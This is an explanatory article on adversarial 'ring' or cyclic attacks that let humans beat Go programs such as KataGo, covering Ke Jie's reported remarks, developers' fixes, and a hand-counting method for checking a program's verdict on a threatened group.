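Ke Jie, who lost all three games to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream reported in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs. The fullest transcript is in 念洲's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！* (2026), a post on the Chinese site NetEase. Ke credited Shibano Ryunosuke, a Japanese professional and programmer who studies the programs' weaknesses, and said Shibano could now give a program a nine-stone handicap. Jiang Weijie, a Chinese professional, had also shown Ke a crushing win against a top-level program.

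Ke said the human player wins these games by pretending to be an idiot, not by being stronger. He said the program does not recognize what the human is doing and always ends up losing stones to a sneak capture. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post on another Chinese site, traces the method to someone who set a very weak program against strong ones. People then found that they could do the same by playing messy moves and letting the program follow along.

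Ke was probably describing the cyclic attack, although neither post mentions a ring. A weak program found that attack, people copied it, and it ends in a capture that the victim program fails to predict. Kellin Pelrine also used it to beat a KataGo bot after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. The other published attacks fit Ke's description badly. The pass attack captures nothing and fails against a modest amount of search, and Pelrine could make the gift attack work only when KataGo played without search. Shibano may have a method of his own, since "messy moves" could describe many strategies.

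The posts are unreliable on details. 念洲 writes in the introduction that Shibano received nine stones, which would make the win unremarkable, but Ke says the program received them. 三言财经 reports that Ke had found the method himself and would certainly have beaten AlphaGo with it. In the transcript, Ke credits other people, and his sentence about AlphaGo breaks off before he says what would have happened. Nobody outside DeepMind can test whether the method would have beaten AlphaGo, because the company never released the program.

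It is also unclear whether the method works on current programs. According to 念洲, Shibano beat older versions of FineArt and KataGo, but Ke spoke of programs that people can beat now. Neither post names the program that Jiang beat. Morse said in the same month that the obvious ring attacks no longer work against KataGo. Morse and Ke could both be right if Jiang's opponent was an old network or a program that had not been trained on rings.

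Ke's change of opinion is easier to establish. 三言财经 recalls that he once called AlphaGo "too perfect" and doubted he could beat it even with three handicap stones. In the livestream he asked whether AI was really all-powerful and whether it was really God. Nothing in the reported remarks suggests that he trusts AI's ordinary moves any less.

### Measurement and testimony

Researchers have measured what happened to the programs much better than what happened to people's trust in them.

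| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions and resisted the original attack | Measured in thousands of games |
| Players used the attack against bots | Game records and forum reports, with few counts of failed attempts |
| Weaker players became too confident in moves that KataGo approves | Morse's impression |
| Shin Jin-seo rejects some of KataGo's recommendations | Morse's recollection of Shin's commentaries |
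| Ke Jie no longer considers the best programs perfect | Ke's own words, in two posts |

The large studies of professional moves cannot show whether professionals relied on programs less after the attack became public, because their data end before then. The figure for how often Shin plays KataGo's preferred move dates from 2022, so it cannot show this either.

Researchers could test whether players' trust changed by comparing how often they followed a program's first choice before and after 2022, in positions with and without large rings of stones. Professional games probably contain too few rings for this. It would be easier to run an experiment that shows players a ring that can't be saved from capture, with or without a program's confident but wrong estimate, and asks them who will win the fight. Nobody appears to have published either kind of study.

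### What developers do and advise

David Wu independently confirmed both attacks, and Wang and colleagues gave him game records to use in KataGo's training. The project already trained on difficult positions that players knew about, but the new positions came from a program built to search for failures.

Players became a second source of information about KataGo's mistakes. Morse told Lantz that the online group that collects these mistakes is still "very excited" about each new one. Players' reports take little effort to collect, but they depend on someone noticing the mistake. A player who trusts KataGo's estimate of a position has no reason to report it as wrong, so deliberate attacks are still needed to find the less visible faults.

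Wu has not told users that the problem is solved, and the project's page of extra networks still has its warnings about very large groups and missing fixes. Players therefore have reason to check which network an app or analysis site runs, because one from before 2023 has had almost no training on rings, however strong it is otherwise.

Adam Gleave, who led the research team, had expected to find weaknesses, but the results convinced him that robustness improves less with scale than he had thought. He recalled that about half the people who commented on his plans had thought such a weakness extremely unlikely, while the other half had thought it too obvious to be worth demonstrating.

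In 2023, Gleave and colleagues published advice that applies to AI systems beyond Go. They considered it unwise to use AI systems in any security-critical setting, where an attacker stands to gain from a failure. They urged serious caution in safety-critical settings, where a failure could do harm without any attacker. They recommended searching deliberately for failures before any high-stakes use, and suggested designing systems that tolerate faults in their parts.

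The Go results best support the call for deliberate testing because, as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited either weakness in about three years of ordinary use.

### Checking a verdict on a ring

A player can use an ordinary analysis board to check a program's evaluation of a ring. The position at move 189 of the game that Pelrine analysed is good for practice because Wang and colleagues published it with the saving move marked. KataGo plays Black, and its ring is in the upper left.

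The first task is to notice the ring. In this game the warning signs were on the board more than a hundred moves before the decision: a large group that enclosed enemy stones and did not have two eyes, and an opponent who kept playing around it. The ring can be incomplete. The one at move 189 is missing a stone, and the team thinks KataGo's network probably treats it as a ring anyway.

Next the player counts liberties by hand, starting at one stone and going round the ring once, without counting any empty point twice. The player keeps a separate count of points that touch both the ring and the inner group. If the inner group has an eye and the ring has none, these shared points help only the inner group, because Black must fill them to capture it, which removes the ring's own liberties.

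An eye space of one, two or three empty points gives a group that many liberties, but one of four points gives it five. White can capture the first three stones that Black plays there, and Black then has to start again in the three-point space left by the capture. White's inner group in Pelrine's game began with a four-point eye space. If the group also has two shared points, Black needs seven moves to capture it, not counting those that White answers inside the eye space.

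Let *B* be the number of liberties that only the ring has, and *W* the inner group's total, including its eye space and the shared points. If there is no ko and the White stones outside are secure, then

- Black wins the race when moving first if *B* ≥ *W*
- White wins the race when moving first if *W* ≥ *B*

With *W* = 7, a ring with six liberties of its own is lost even if Black moves first. Black cannot capture an inner group with two eyes, so Black has to save the ring another way.

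The count covers only the race, so the player should also play out the position. As Black, the player should try to connect the ring to a living group, capture some of the stones around it and win the race inside. As White, the player should fill the ring's liberties even when the program ranks those moves near the bottom. If the program chose White's moves, it would probably play elsewhere and never test the ring.

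At move 189, the player can compare the marked point, which saves the ring, with the move KataGo chose, after which Pelrine found no escape. In the adversary's wins against a ten-million-visit search, the quickest capture came about eight moves after the last chance to prevent it, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A line of about 14 moves from the decisive move should therefore usually be long enough to show the capture.

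Raising the visits is a useful further check, but the answer may change more than once. The team tested ten similar positions at several levels of search, and four of them show how differently the program can respond:

| Visits | Position A | Position B | Position C | Position D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5,000 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 50,000 | right | right | unclear | wrong |
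| 100,000 | right | unclear | unclear | wrong |
| 250,000 | right | right | unclear | wrong |
| 500,000 | right | right | unclear | wrong |

"Unclear" means that KataGo's first choice only postponed the decision, usually with a threat that White has to answer. The player can put the threat and White's reply on the board and then run the analysis again. A recommendation that stays the same with more visits can still be wrong. In Position D, someone who raised the visits from 5,000 to 500,000 would see the same wrong recommendation every time.

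The last step is to play the line forward and watch the win estimate. If it falls from 99% to almost nothing within a move or two without an obvious blunder, the earlier figure was probably wrong. A real ko fight can also cause such a swing, so it is only a reason to recount. A steady estimate is even less conclusive, because KataGo's can stay high until just before the capture. The coloured map of who will own each point isn't an independent check, since it comes from the same network.

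If a player's hand count disagrees with the program's estimate, the player should settle the question by playing out the sequence. If the ring is captured despite every reasonable defence, the estimate no longer matters. If one defence works, the player has found the move that saves the ring.

### Why a second program adds little

A player might instead ask another program. How much its agreement is worth depends on how often it would also be wrong when the first one is. If the first program says that a ring is safe and the second agrees, the odds change like this:

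$$\text{new odds of safe}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{second agrees}\mid\text{ring is safe})}{P(\text{second agrees}\mid\text{ring is doomed})}$$

Suppose the player thinks the ring is equally likely to be safe or doomed, and the second program would call a safe ring safe 99% of the time. If the two programs share the fault, the second might also call a doomed ring safe 97% of the time, so its agreement would raise the player's estimate that the ring is safe from 50% to only 50.5%. If the second program caught 80% of the first one's mistakes, its agreement would raise that estimate to 83%.

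These numbers are invented, but the first case resembles the real one. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged the ring positions that Wu gave them. He has also said that Go programs differ in which of several nearly equal moves they prefer, so a second program may recommend a move that happens to save the ring without having detected any danger. The player should compare the two programs' predictions for the ring itself as well as their first choices.

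A recent KataGo network is better for checking an older network's evaluations because it has trained on ring-shaped groups. But earlier repaired networks lost to new versions of the attack, so this check helps most with shapes the developers already know about.

A check that uses no neural network would be more independent. *Analysing KataGo* compares the program with a solver that calculates exact scores and best moves for specially built endgame puzzles. A large ring of stones in the middle of a game lacks the structure the solver needs, so the nearest equivalent there is a person counting by hand.

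In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, the programmer Bram Cohen considers the weakness very difficult to patch and calls for "a bridge between intuition and logic". The hand check combines the two on a small scale, since the program suggests which moves look good and the player works out whether the group can be captured.

### How much this matters for ordinary games

Morse finds such exploits "kind of boring" because each one works only until the developers train KataGo on it. He compares searching for them to hunting for a human player's mistakes, which he considers rude and pointless. Anyone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games has good reason to agree that the exploit matters little. If threatened rings are as rare as Wu estimates, a player who reviews 200 games a year would see one less than once in five years.

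The opposite view is that a confidence figure should never settle a question alone. The best argument for this is that KataGo can give the same 99% for a safe ring and a doomed one, so players can't tell from the figure whether it is reliable. The gift attack showed that this problem isn't limited to rings.

This rule is impractical if taken literally, though. Spending five minutes on each move of a 250-move game would take almost 21 hours. For most of those moves, the player would also have nothing better to check against, because KataGo evaluates the whole board more accurately than any human. A player who overruled it on every doubtful opening move would usually choose worse moves.

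The rule makes much more sense for questions that a person can answer independently. If the result depends on whether one large group can be captured, a player can count in a few minutes and may find that the estimate is wrong. Even if repairing the network by training it on rings had cut its error rate in such positions to 10%, a five-minute check would still be slightly worth making in the earlier example, where the break-even rate was about 8%.

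According to Morse, some Go broadcasts now show KataGo's win rate and score in a bar on the screen. In an ordinary game, the bar is a better guide than most viewers' own judgement, but it can be wrong when the board has a large ring of stones with fewer than two eyes. In that case, the commentator should count the ring's liberties before telling the audience who is winning.
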